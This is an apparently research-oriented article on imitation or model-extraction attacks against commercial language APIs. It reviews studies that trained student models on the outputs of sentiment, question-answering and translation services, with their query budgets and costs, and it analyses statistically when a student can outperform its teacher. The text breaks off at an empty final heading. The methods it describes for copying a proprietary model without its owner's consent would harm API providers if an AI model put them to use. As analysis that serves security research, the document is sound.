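# Imitation attacks on language APIs in which the student model beats its teacher

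## What an imitation attack is and how student and teacher are compared

Many companies sell access to a language model through an interface called an API. A customer sends text and gets back an answer, such as a translation or a verdict on the text's tone. The API is a black box if the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), training data and internal values private. In an imitation attack, an outsider sends texts to such an API, collects the answers and trains a new model on them without the owner's consent. The queried model is the teacher and the new one is the student. Security papers usually call the teacher the "victim" and the attack "model extraction" or "model stealing".

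A student is often a cheaper and slightly worse version of its teacher, but it can also be more accurate. In *Student Surpasses Teacher*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) trained a student on the answers of IBM's commercial sentiment service. On a test of financial texts, the service chose the right category 58.7% of the time and the student 85.0%. It is not obvious how a student trained only on the service's answers could make so many fewer mistakes than the service.

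### The two steps

In an imitation attack, the attacker gathers texts of the kind the student will have to handle and sends each text *x* to the teacher, which returns an answer *t(x)*. The attacker then trains the student *s* to reproduce those answers by adjusting its weights to minimise the average of a loss L(*s(x)*, *t(x)*) over the collected texts. This loss does not include the correct answer *y*. The company used correct answers earlier, when it trained the teacher by minimising L(*t(x)*, *y*) over its own human-labelled texts. The attacker takes no part in that training and sees only its result.

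How much the student learns from each answer depends on the answer's form. Suppose the teacher gives a review a score of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative". This pair of scores is a soft label, while the word "positive" alone is a hard label. Xu and colleagues use cross-entropy as the loss, so if *q* is the student's own score for "positive", training on the soft label minimises −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. Training on the hard label minimises −log *q*, which keeps falling until *q* reaches 1. The hard label therefore pushes the student's score towards 1 on a text that the teacher scored at only 0.7. Sentiment services commonly return scores, but the translation services that Xu and colleagues queried returned only words, which amount to a string of hard labels.

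The attacker needs texts but no human labels for them, which is much of the attraction because labels cost money. The attacker usually also has a public pretrained model such as BERT, a network that Google trained on large amounts of ordinary text and released for anyone to adapt. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) trained question-answering students on a teacher's answers to nonsense questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A student built on BERT scored 4.5 points (on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer) below a BERT model trained on the real questions and answers. A smaller network without that pretraining lost about 20 points when nonsense replaced the real questions. So not all of the student's ability comes from the teacher, and a student that starts from a good public model may have resources that its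 teacher lacks.

The texts need not resemble the teacher's training data either. The source domain is the kind of text the company trained the teacher on, and the target domain is the kind the attacker wants the student to handle. In some experiments, Xu and colleagues trained their own teachers on long film reviews or general German–English translation, then built students for financial texts, law or the Koran.

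### From permitted copying to theft

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and owners first used it on their own models. A large network, or an average of several, is accurate but takes a lot of computation to run, so the owner trains a small "student" network to reproduce its scores. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, tried this on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained only on the correct labels, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's scores, known as soft labels. Adding soft labels removed 72 of the student's 79 extra errors, but it was still less accurate than the large network.

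Soft labels work this well because the scores for wrong answers carry information, such as whether a particular handwritten 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7. Hinton and colleagues demonstrated this by removing every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against answering "3", though they chose the size of that correction using the test set, which somewhat inflates the figure. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small scores the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

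In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used copying to attack two commercial services, Amazon's and BigML's. Their teachers were models they had trained in their own accounts, and these were simple enough that they could often copy them by solving equations. A logistic regression with *d* inputs has *d* weights *w* and one constant *β*, and it returns the score 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *β*)). Each returned score gives one linear equation in the unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for all of them. On Amazon's service, the researchers produced an exact equivalent of a digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds. When they assumed a service that returned only hard labels, they could still match the targets on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

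In 2016, the aim was to train a student that gave the same answer as its teacher on close to 100% of inputs. A student cannot surpass its teacher by that standard, because any improvement would count as a copying error.

### Accuracy and agreement

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two goals an attacker might have. Accuracy is how often a model's answer matches the human label. Agreement, which they call fidelity, is how often the student's answer matches the teacher's. An attacker who wants to probe the teacher for weaknesses needs agreement, even on the teacher's mistakes, while one who wants a product to sell needs accuracy. The second attacker's goal, they write, is to "match (or exceed)" the teacher. They call this the easiest goal in their scheme because the student doesn't need to reproduce the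 teacher's errors. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) makes the same distinction.

An example with ten texts shows how the two measures can differ. Each text is either positive or negative, and the teacher is right on texts 1 to 7 and wrong on texts 8 to 10.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | – |
| Perfect copy | 70% | 100% |
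| Student that differs on texts 8 and 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Student that differs on texts 1 and 2 | 50% | 80% |

The perfect copy makes all three of the teacher's errors, so it has the same accuracy. The two imperfect students agree with the teacher equally often, yet one is forty percentage points more accurate than the other. In general, the student's accuracy equals the teacher's, plus the share of texts on which only the student is right, minus the share on which only the teacher is right. A student can therefore beat its teacher only by disagreeing with it and being right in more of those disagreements than the teacher is. The share of texts on which they disagree must be at least as large as the student's lead. The student of IBM's service led by 26.3 points, so the two must have given different answers on at least 26.3% of the texts.

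A student can disagree with its teacher even when conditions favor exact copying. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of an image classifier that was about 90% accurate, giving the copying process every advantage, including the same random starting weights and the same order of examples. Agreement on the test images still reached only 93.7%. Such disagreement can raise or lower the student's accuracy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a film-review classifier into a student of identical design, using soft labels and no human labels. The teacher scored 79.4%, the student scored 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5% of the reviews. Because there were only two possible verdicts, exactly one model was right wherever they differed. The student's one-point lead is therefore the net result of the student alone being right on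 about 7.3% of the reviews and the teacher alone on about 6.3%.

When Stanton and colleagues made a better teacher by averaging five classifiers, the teacher's accuracy rose to 82.2% and its agreement with the student rose to 90.8%, but the student reached only 81.2% accuracy. Departing from the teacher helps the student when the teacher's advantage is small, but lowers the student's accuracy when that advantage is large.

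High agreement between student and teacher is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because two accurate models agree on most texts even if neither has queried the other. For example, models that are 75% and 95% accurate must agree on at least 70% of a test. Stanton and colleagues therefore train a second student on an unrelated teacher and check whether the real student agrees with the original teacher more often than the second student does. A claim that the student beat its teacher doesn't need this control, because it depends only on accuracy.

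### What "surpasses" can mean

The strongest claim is that the student beats the teacher on the teacher's own domain, the kind of text the company built it for. The early security literature has little evidence for this. The student models that Krishna and colleagues trained stayed below their teachers. In sentiment classification, the better student reached 91.4%, against the teacher's 93.1%. Stanton and colleagues did find a student that beat its teacher in the teacher's own domain, film reviews, but only by one point, and the teacher was a modest model.

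A student may instead do better than its teacher on a new domain. Xu and colleagues interpret the IBM result this way, although the makeup of IBM's training data is not public. Doing better on a new domain can matter just as much commercially, since a customer with financial documents doesn't benefit from a service's accuracy on film reviews. But it doesn't show whether the student would do much worse than its teacher on everything else.

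The claim that a student beats its teacher is weakest when the owner has deliberately degraded the teacher's answers as a defence. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues added heavy random noise to a sentiment model's scores, which cut its accuracy on short film reviews from 87.9% to 78.1%. A student trained on the noisy answers scored 88.0%, almost ten points above the degraded service but only 0.1 points above the original model. The student had averaged out the noise, which counts against the defence, but nearly all of the student's lead came from the drop in accuracy that the noise had caused.

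Beating the teacher is different from beating an in-domain model, which is a model trained on human labels from the target domain. Jagielski and colleagues counted an image attack as a success because their student reached 64.5% accuracy, while a model trained in the same way on human labels reached 62.5%. The student was still 19.7 points below its teacher, which reached 84.2%.

### A fair comparison

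The test texts must carry human labels. If the teacher's own answers served as the key, the teacher would score 100% by definition and no student could beat it. Both models must also be scored on the same texts by the same rules. This takes care in translation, where the usual measure is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of the words and short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. The score depends on how the software splits and cleans the reference text. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common settings. Xu and colleagues report gains of 0.3 to 1.6 points over single commercial translation services, so a mismatch in scoring could produce or erase any of them.

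Training involves chance, so a single run is weak evidence. Xu and colleagues trained each student five times and report the spread. For the student of IBM's service, the standard deviation was 0.8 points, far smaller than the student's lead over the service. Repeated runs do not reduce the effect of luck in the choice of test texts, because every run is scored on the same ones. Only a larger test would do that, and the financial test had just 396 texts.

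A test set of 396 texts is large enough to show that a lead of that size is unlikely to be chance. The standard check, McNemar's test, uses only the number of texts on which the student alone is right, *b*, and the number on which the teacher alone is right, *c*. It computes (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty if the models were equally good. The student led IBM's service by about 104 texts and was wrong on about 59, so *c* is at most about 59 and *b* at most about 163. Even those limits, the least favourable case for the student, give a value near 49. A one-point lead on the same test would be about four texts, and if only one model were right on 50 texts in all, the value would be about 0.3.

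Many reported leads are closer to one point than to twenty-six. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the smallest difference a test can reliably detect, meaning that a real difference of that size has an 80% chance of producing a significant result. The estimate was about one point for a widely used set of 1,821 short film reviews, which Xu and colleagues also used to test their students. It assumes two excellent models that seldom disagree; the difference must be larger for weaker models that disagree more often. For translation, Card and colleagues estimated about a 75% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 BLEU with 2,000 test sentences. Xu and colleagues' law and Koran tests had only 1,000 each.

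## The first attacks on translation services and BERT classifiers

The first student models trained on the outputs of language APIs mostly scored slightly below their teachers. A few scored higher, by between 0.1 BLEU points and one percentage point of accuracy. The researchers attributed these higher scores to self-distillation, in which retraining a model on its own outputs improves it.

### Students trained on nonsense

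To find out how little an attacker needs, Krishna and colleagues trained BERT teachers on four tasks and gave the attacker none of the training texts. The queries were either strings of random words or sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Questions about a Wikipedia paragraph were made by drawing words from it at random and putting a word like "what" in front. For example, a paragraph on Ottoman forces in the winter of 1915 was paired with the question "For The proximity to the from untenable more?" The teacher's answer was "Ottoman forces".

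| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Teacher | Student, random words | Student, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Finding an answer in a paragraph | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes/no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | failed to train | 66.8 |

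The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the third row, which uses the 100-point overlap score. In that row, the student trained on Wikipedia paragraphs reached 95% of its teacher's score. The yes/no student did much worse, given that always choosing the more common answer would score 62.1%. With fifty times as many queries, which cost about $516, it reached 72.7%. Returning only hard labels, without the teacher's scores, lowered the students' results by less than one point on each of the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

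The attack's weak point was the text of its queries. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering teachers that differed only in their random starting point. The five gave nearly the same answers to real questions (an overlap of 90.4), but the overlap fell to 53.0 on the nonsense questions built from Wikipedia. Much of a teacher's answer to a nonsense question therefore depends on chance in its training, and a student that copies it is learning noise. Students did better when trained only on the queries on which the five teachers agreed.

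XLNet, a public pretrained model that outperformed BERT on many tasks, also fell short of the BERT teacher when Krishna and colleagues trained it on the teacher's answers to nonsense. It scored 89.2, which was better than a BERT student. Trained on the real questions and human answers, it scored 92.8, two points above the teacher. On real questions, however, the teacher's answers were about as useful for training as human ones. A small network without BERT's pretraining scored 79.5 when trained on the teacher's answers and 79.6 when trained on human answers to the same questions.

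### Copying Google, Bing and Systran

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked commercial translation services. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences from a public dataset to Google, Bing and Systran, collected the German translations and trained a separate student on each service's output. They then used BLEU to score the services and students on news, the kind of text they had sent, and on transcripts of TED talks, a different kind.

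| Service | News: service | News: student | TED talks: service | TED talks: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

Every student scored lower than its service, by at most 0.5 points on news and 0.9 on the talks. For Nepali to English, where good public training data is scarce, Google scored 22.1 and its student 22.0, while the best public system had reached only 15.1. At official prices, the English–German queries would have cost about $12,800 from Google or $6,000 from Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker who collected the same translations from a free web demo would pay about $10 for rented computers.

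Before attacking the services, the researchers tested imitation on their own teacher models, which translated German TED talks into English. In the test closest to pure copying, the student had the same design as its teacher and trained on the same German sentences, with the teacher's translations in place of the human ones. The student scored 34.4 on TED talks, against the teacher's 34.6. On news, which neither model had trained on, the student scored 19.9 and the teacher 19.8. A second student, with a different design from its teacher, also beat its teacher on news, by 19.3 to 19.2.

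These leads are too small to be strong evidence. A tenth of a point is the smallest difference that scores with one decimal can show, and Card and colleagues estimate that a translation test can fail to detect a difference of even a full point. The other three local students scored 0.5 to 0.9 points below their teachers on news.

The evidence is firmer that the student, trained on machine translations, improved faster than the teacher had when trained on human translations of the same sentences. Wallace and colleagues suggest that this is because machine translations are simpler. A human translator may render the same phrase in several ways, whereas their teacher chose the word it scored highest at each step, so a student has fewer variants to learn. The student still ended 0.2 points behind the teacher on TED talks.

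### Small wins on four classification tests

The clearest early cases of students beating their teachers come from He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*. They trained BERT teachers on four datasets, to classify sentiment in American customer reviews from Trustpilot (TP-US) and Yelp reviews, and topic in AG News articles and blog posts. In one condition, the attacker had the teacher's training texts without the human labels and asked the teacher to label them. In the other, the attacker sent Amazon reviews or CNN and Daily Mail articles.

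| Test | Test texts | Teacher | Student, teacher's own texts | Student's lead in texts | Best student, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-US | 2,767 | 85.53% | 86.48% | +26.3 | 85.82% |
| Yelp | 1,000 | 95.57% | 95.72% | +1.5 | 94.95% |
| AG News | 1,457 | 94.47% | 94.54% | +1.0 | 92.26% |
| Blog | 887 | 97.07% | 96.77% | −2.7 | 92.75% |

The leads on Yelp and AG News amount to one or two texts, and the deficit on Blog to about three, so these three tests are effectively ties. (The leads include fractions because the scores are averages over five training runs.) The TP-US lead is larger, at 26 texts, but by McNemar's test it is significant only if exactly one of the two models is right on fewer than about 176 texts, or 6.4% of the test set. He and colleagues do not report that number. In the film-review experiment by Stanton and colleagues it was 13.5%, and at that rate the TP-US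 lead would give a test statistic of about 1.8, well below the 3.84 needed for significance.

Attackers also rarely have the teacher's own training texts. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) relaxed this condition by training the teacher on one half of each dataset and querying it with the other. The TP-US student still beat its teacher, scoring 86.53%, so its lead did not depend on seeing the teacher's training texts. The Yelp student's lead shrank to the equivalent of less than one text, and the AG News and Blog students did worse than their teachers.

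Chen and colleagues also used a smaller, harder version of AG News. The teacher scored 79.99%, a student trained on the teacher's answers to its own texts scored 80.83%, and a student trained on its answers to the other half scored 80.10%. Across the five tests, students led by close to a full point only against the two least accurate teachers. This would make sense if retraining corrects some of a teacher's mistakes, because a teacher that is already right on 95% of texts has few to correct. However, two cases are weak evidence for a pattern.

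He et al. trained 32 students on texts from elsewhere, using two sources and four query budgets for each dataset. The only student to beat its teacher was a TP-US student trained on five times as many Amazon reviews as the teacher had training texts, and it classified about eight more texts correctly. The Blog students fell furthest short. The one trained on a tenth as many news articles as its teacher had training texts reached 18% accuracy.

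Xu and colleagues later presented their work as the first step towards showing that an attacker could surpass the copied model. These results qualify that claim, because three of the researchers, Qiongkai Xu, Xuanli He and Lingjuan Lyu, had already reported the leads on TP-US and Yelp. Their earlier paper also reported a larger lead over teachers whose answers they had deliberately corrupted with noise. But the teachers in those tests were the researchers' own models, and none of the students that Wallace and colleagues trained on commercial services had outperformed the service it copied.

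### Why retraining on a model's own answers can help

He and colleagues attribute their small leads to self-distillation, citing the image experiments in *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018). In self-distillation, an owner trains a network on human labels, then trains a fresh network of the same design to reproduce the first one's scores on the same examples. The second network can do better than the first, even though it has no more capacity and receives no new facts about the task.

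On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, one network misclassified 18.25% of the test images. A student of the same design, trained only on that network's scores, misclassified 16.95%. Adding the human labels back raised the student's error rate to 17.68%. Furlanello and colleagues tried eight designs on this dataset, and the student beat its teacher in seven of them. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten categories, the student did so in five of eight.

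Hinton and colleagues had argued that the scores for wrong answers explain the benefit. Furlanello and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling those scores among the wrong categories, and left the teacher's top score on the right category. The student's error was 17.84%, so roughly a third of the improvement remained even though the scores no longer contained any information about which categories resemble each other.

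In a second test, they trained students on human labels and weighted each image by the teacher's confidence in its top answer. The error for the same network was again 17.84%. Low-confidence images are more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled, and the student gains by giving them less weight. But the effect was unreliable, because the two largest networks gained nothing from the weights.

The results for language were less encouraging for an attacker. Furlanello and colleagues also retrained two models that predict the next word of a text. The students improved on their teachers' perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty, which fell from 80.05 to 76.97 for the smaller model and from 71.87 to 68.56 for the larger. But this worked only when the students trained on the correct next words as well as the teacher's scores, and an attacker who has only the API's answers doesn't have the correct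 words. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that language differed from images because the image teachers had fitted their training data almost perfectly and the language teachers had not.

### Self-distillation as added regularisation

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) gave a mathematical account of self-distillation in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. Regularisation is any pressure during training towards simpler functions, which discourages a model from memorising noise in its training labels. They claim that each round of self-distillation adds more of this pressure, even if the training settings stay the same.

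They study a simplified learner. Given *K* training examples *x*ₖ with labels *y*ₖ, it picks the function *f* with the smallest complexity *R*(*f*) among all those that satisfy

(1/*K*) Σ (*f*(*x*ₖ) − *y*ₖ)² ≤ ε.

It finds the simplest function whose average squared error on the training labels stays within a tolerance ε. One can break the list of labels into *K* basic patterns, as one breaks a sound into tones. Each pattern has a positive number *d*, which is larger when a simpler function can produce the pattern. Mobahi and colleagues show that the fitted function retains a share *d*/(*c* + *d*) of each pattern, where *c* is a positive number that depends on the tolerance. The share is always below 1 and is lowest for the most complicated patterns.

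Self-distillation takes the fitted values as the new labels and fits again, so the shares multiply. Take two patterns with *d* = 9 and *d* = 1, and hold *c* at 1 for simplicity (in the full theory it changes from round to round):

| Fit | Simple pattern retained | Complicated pattern retained |
|---|---|---|
| First (the teacher) | 90% | 50% |
| Second (the student) | 81% | 25% |
| Third | 73% | 12.5% |

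Suppose the simple pattern is mostly the true relationship and the complicated one is mostly errors in the labels. The student then drops half of the error its teacher had kept but only a tenth of the true relationship, so it can be more accurate than its teacher without any new information.

Repetition eventually does harm for the same mathematical reason. Each round also shrinks the simple pattern, and eventually the function is too simple to fit even the true relationship, which is called underfitting. In the end the labels become so small that the function that is zero everywhere falls within the tolerance. The learner picks it because it is the simplest function, and every later round returns zero as well. Mobahi and colleagues prove that this collapse cannot happen before a certain number of rounds, which is larger when the tolerance is tighter.

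Self-distillation separates simple patterns from complicated ones more sharply than a single fit with a looser tolerance does. Loosening the tolerance raises *c*, but however large *c* becomes, a single fit in the example can favour the simple pattern over the complicated one by a factor of at most 9, the ratio of the two *d*s. Two fits can favour it by a factor of up to 81.

To test the theory, Mobahi and colleagues ran chains of more than ten rounds of self-distillation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten repetitions of each chain. Accuracy on the original training labels fell from round to round. Accuracy on the test images rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. They also trained ordinary networks, stopping early at the same training error as the self-distilled networks, and the two kinds performed differently on the test images.

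The theory fits an imitation attack only loosely. It assumes squared error, although similar results appeared with the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use, and it describes neural networks only to the extent that very wide ones behave like the simplified learner. More importantly, it assumes that student and teacher train on the same inputs. He and colleagues met that condition when they used the teacher's own texts. An attacker with other texts collects the teacher's answers on unfamiliar material, where the teacher makes new mistakes that smoothing cannot correct. Consistent with this, only one of the 32 students that He and colleagues trained on other texts beat its teacher.

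The form of the API's answers also matters. If a teacher reproduces every human label on its training texts and the API returns only hard labels, an attacker who sends those texts gets the human labels back, and the student trains on the same data as the teacher did. Soft labels avoid this because they include the probability the teacher assigns to each class. Translations also avoid it, because a translation model rarely reproduces the human version word for word.

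### Rival explanations

Before regularisation was proposed as the reason such students improve, *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) attributed the benefit to the richer signal in a full set of scores. The shuffling experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because students improved even when most of the scores carried false information about resemblance between classes. *BAM!* also warns that a student trained only to imitate may stay close to its teacher's level. To address this, it gradually shifts the student from the teacher's scores to human labels during training, which a model's owner can do but an attacker without labels cannot.

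According to *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019), each generation inherits what the previous network knew and learns more from the data, so its internal representations grow richer. This account fits students that also see the correct labels, as the ones in that paper did. It does not easily explain why later generations got worse in the long chains that Mobahi and colleagues trained on outputs alone, since steady enrichment should bring continued gains, or at least a plateau.

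Later evidence also limits how much self-distillation can explain. The 2020 survey *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* reports that success over several generations depends heavily on the network's design, and that averaging all the generations gives no better result than averaging the same number of networks trained from scratch. A student may gain by smoothing away the errors of one overfitted network, but a teacher that averages several networks has much less of this error left to remove. That may be why Stanton and colleagues' film-review student did worse than its averaged teacher.

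An owner can also use self-distillation, retraining the model on its own answers before selling it. In the text experiments, this raised accuracy by at most about one point, so it is unlikely to explain a lead as large as the student's 26 points over IBM's sentiment service.

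## Students that beat their teachers on a new domain

Xu and colleagues got larger leads over the teacher by moving the student to a kind of text that was not in the teacher's training data. Besides attacking commercial services, they simulated the attack with their own teacher models, so they knew what data each teacher was trained on and could give teacher and student the same design.

### From film reviews to company news

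The sentiment teachers were trained on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews labeled positive or negative. One target domain, SST, consists of short film reviews and is close to the source domain. The other, FST, consists of sentences from financial news. The translation teachers were trained on WMT14, a general German–English collection, and the target domains were legal texts and the Koran. After the attack, teacher and student were evaluated on the same test data from the target domain.

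| Target domain | Teacher | Student | Lead | In-domain model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 87.92% | 90.13% | +2.21 | 91.49% | 62% |
| Financial texts (FST) | 74.94% | 83.59% | +8.65 | 97.72% | 38% |
| Legal texts (BLEU) | 23.33 | 23.82 | +0.49 | 38.52 | 3% |

The last column shows the student's lead over the teacher as a fraction of the gap between the teacher and the in-domain model, which was trained on human labels from the target domain.

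In both sentiment rows, only the student was trained on the target domain. Teacher and student are both BERT networks with the same number of weights and the same pretraining, so the student's advantage did not come from a better network. Self-distillation may have contributed, but it raised accuracy by at most about one point in the earlier text experiments.

Chance would also not easily produce either sentiment lead. Even in the least favourable case for the student, where the teacher was right on every text the student got wrong, McNemar's test gives a value of about 7.2 for the financial texts and 4.1 for the short film reviews, both above the threshold of 3.84. The exact size of the leads is less certain. Elsewhere in their paper, Xu and colleagues report 90.44% and 82.03% for what appears to be the same pair of models, so the financial result can shift by a point and a half between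 sets of runs.

Xu and colleagues chose training settings, such as the learning rate and number of passes through the data, in preliminary experiments on the target domains, which may have favoured the students slightly. If they compared those settings using human labels, the students benefited from information a real attacker would not have.

### Why a film-review model struggles with financial news

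The financial sentences come from *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, Sinha and colleagues, 2013), which collected English news about companies listed in Helsinki. Sixteen people with a background in finance judged whether each sentence was good, bad or neutral news for an investor. The tone of such sentences often depends on what is rising or falling, since a fall in profit is bad news but a fall in debt is good news. One example is "The number of collection errors fell considerably, and operations speeded up". A model that had learned from film reviews that "errors" is a bad word could easily classify it as negative.

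The teacher's 74.94% accuracy is probably only slightly better than a program that always answers "positive" would achieve. Malo and colleagues labelled 4,840 sentences, 28.2% of them positive and 12.5% negative, or about 1,970 in total. Xu and colleagues used 1,968, so they probably left out the neutral ones. If their test set has the same mix of positive and negative sentences, the program would be right about 69% of the time. On 396 test texts, the teacher would beat it by about 22 texts and the student by about 57.

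An in-domain model, by contrast, got 97.72% right, which is close to the limit set by human agreement. Malo and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed on 98.7% of the sentences that both considered positive or negative. The task is therefore easy for a model with the right training, and a student has plenty of room to improve on a teacher that lacks it.

The student could improve on the teacher because the teacher was right on three texts in four. From those texts it could learn which expressions go with good and bad company news, then apply this to sentences the teacher had mislabeled. This works only where the teacher's mistakes are scattered. If the teacher always treats "fell" as bad news, the student has no reason to learn otherwise. Such consistent errors may be why the student still scored 14 points below the in-domain model.

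Xu and colleagues advise API providers to defend against these attacks by covering more domains. If the teacher already performs well on financial news, for example, an attacker gains less by training a student to specialise in it.

### Small gains in translation

In the main comparison, the translation students beat their teachers by about one BLEU point or less and stayed far below the in-domain models. On legal texts, the student in the table scored half a point above its teacher, while the in-domain model scored fifteen points above the teacher. With 1,000 test sentences, a half-point difference is too small to establish that the student was better.

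Xu and colleagues write that all their students outperform the original models, but one student scored 10.30 on the Koran texts, while its teacher scored 10.33. The difference is far too small to matter in itself, but it means that moving to a new domain doesn't guarantee an improvement.

A likely reason for the difference between the tasks is the number of possible answers. Sentiment classification has only two labels here, so even a model that guesses is often correct, and a student can learn the correct pattern from many imperfect labels. A translation model that was never trained on a legal term may not produce the term's standard translation once in two million sentences. The student's training data then doesn't contain the right answer, and averaging the teacher's answers cannot supply it.

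### The domain-adaptation bound

To explain their results, Xu and colleagues turn to the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that learn in one domain and work in another. The starting point is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It puts a ceiling on the target-domain error of any classifier *h*. In the notation of a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, the ceiling is

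ε_target(*h*) ≤ ε_source(*h*) + 2*d* + *g*.

Here ε_source(*h*) is how often *h* is wrong in the source domain. The distance *d* measures how differently the two domains distribute their texts. It is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between a set's share of one domain and its share of the other. The quantity *g* is the average difference between the correct labels that the two domains would assign to the same text, averaged over whichever domain gives the smaller result. For example, "predictable" is a criticism of a film but may be praise for a company's earnings. Ben-David and colleagues expect *g* to be small in practice.

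Xu and colleagues adapt the ceiling to an imitation attack by using the last term to measure how far the student *s* departs from the teacher *t*:

ε_target(*s*) ≤ ε_source(*t*) + 2*d* + *m*(*s*, *t*).

The term *m*(*s*, *t*) is the average difference between the student's and the teacher's answers, again in whichever domain it is smaller. This version of the bound holds if the correct label of a text is the same in both domains. The attacker can't change the teacher's source error or the distance between the domains, but training the student to imitate the teacher more closely reduces *m* and so lowers the upper bound on the student's error.

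Under this formula, no student can have a lower error limit than its teacher, because the teacher imitates itself perfectly and so *m*(*t*, *t*) = 0. Suppose the teacher errs on 8% of source texts, *d* is 0.1, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 12% of texts in either domain. The limit is then 28% for the teacher and 40% for the student. The errors on the financial texts, about 25% for the teacher and 16% for the student, fit within these limits, but they would also fit if the two were swapped. The limits therefore don't determine which model has the smaller error, and here the better model has the higher limit.

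Using the student's own source error as the first term, as the original theorem does, doesn't help. The teacher trained on long film reviews and the student did not, so the teacher would normally have the lower error on those reviews too.

The ceiling is also too high to be informative for domains as different as these. If 95% of the long film reviews have more than 50 words and only 5% of the financial sentences do, then *d* is at least 0.9, and the formula allows an error rate of more than 180%. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is stricter than necessary and that finite samples cannot give an accurate estimate of it.

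Their second theorem uses a milder distance, which counts only the differences that classifiers of the permitted kind can detect. One can estimate it from unlabelled texts. The theorem also adds λ, the combined error of the single model that does best on the two domains together:

ε_target(*h*) ≤ ε_source(*h*) + ½*d*′ + λ.

If one network could learn both film reviews and financial news, λ would be small and the upper bound could be useful. But *d*′ and λ are the same for every model, so the bounds for teacher and student differ only in source error, and the teacher's would again be smaller.

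Another result in the same paper comes closer to describing what the student gains. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that trains on labelled texts from both domains and gives the target texts a weight α between 0 and 1. The penalty for the distance between the domains is then (1 − α)(½*d*′ + λ). A student in an imitation attack trains only on target texts, so α is 1 and the penalty is zero. However, the theorem assumes correct labels, and the student has only the teacher's answers, so the teacher's errors on the new domain become wrong labels in the student's training data.

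How often the student agrees with those labels doesn't determine whether it beats the teacher either, because two students with the same agreement rate can differ widely in accuracy. The student beats the teacher only if it corrects more of the teacher's mistakes than it adds of its own, and neither theorem gives a condition for that.

### Several teachers at once

An attacker can also buy answers from more than one company. With *K* teachers, Xu and colleagues average the loss over all of them. For each text *x*, the student minimises

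(1/*K*) Σₖ L(*s*(*x*), *t*ₖ(*x*)).

Suppose one teacher scores a review 0.9 for "positive" and another scores it 0.3. If the student's score is *q*, the average of the two cross-entropy losses is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.6, the average of the teachers' scores. The more confident teacher thus has more influence on the student's answer.

An attacker with two teachers can pool their answers, so that each text appears twice in the training set with different scores, or average the scores and list each text once. The student minimises the same function either way, because cross-entropy is linear in the teacher's scores. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods using one teacher built on BERT and another built on RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved pretraining recipe.

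| Combination of BERT and RoBERTa teachers | SST | FST |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers | 91.57% | 90.53% |
| Averaged scores | 91.58% | 90.89% |

The differences are smaller than the spread between runs. Pooling doubles the number of examples in each pass through the training set, so the similar results also make it unlikely that the student benefits just from more training steps. Xu and colleagues used pooling in all their other experiments because it also works for translation. Averaging translations would need scores for each word, and the commercial services return only the words.

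### What a majority can and cannot correct

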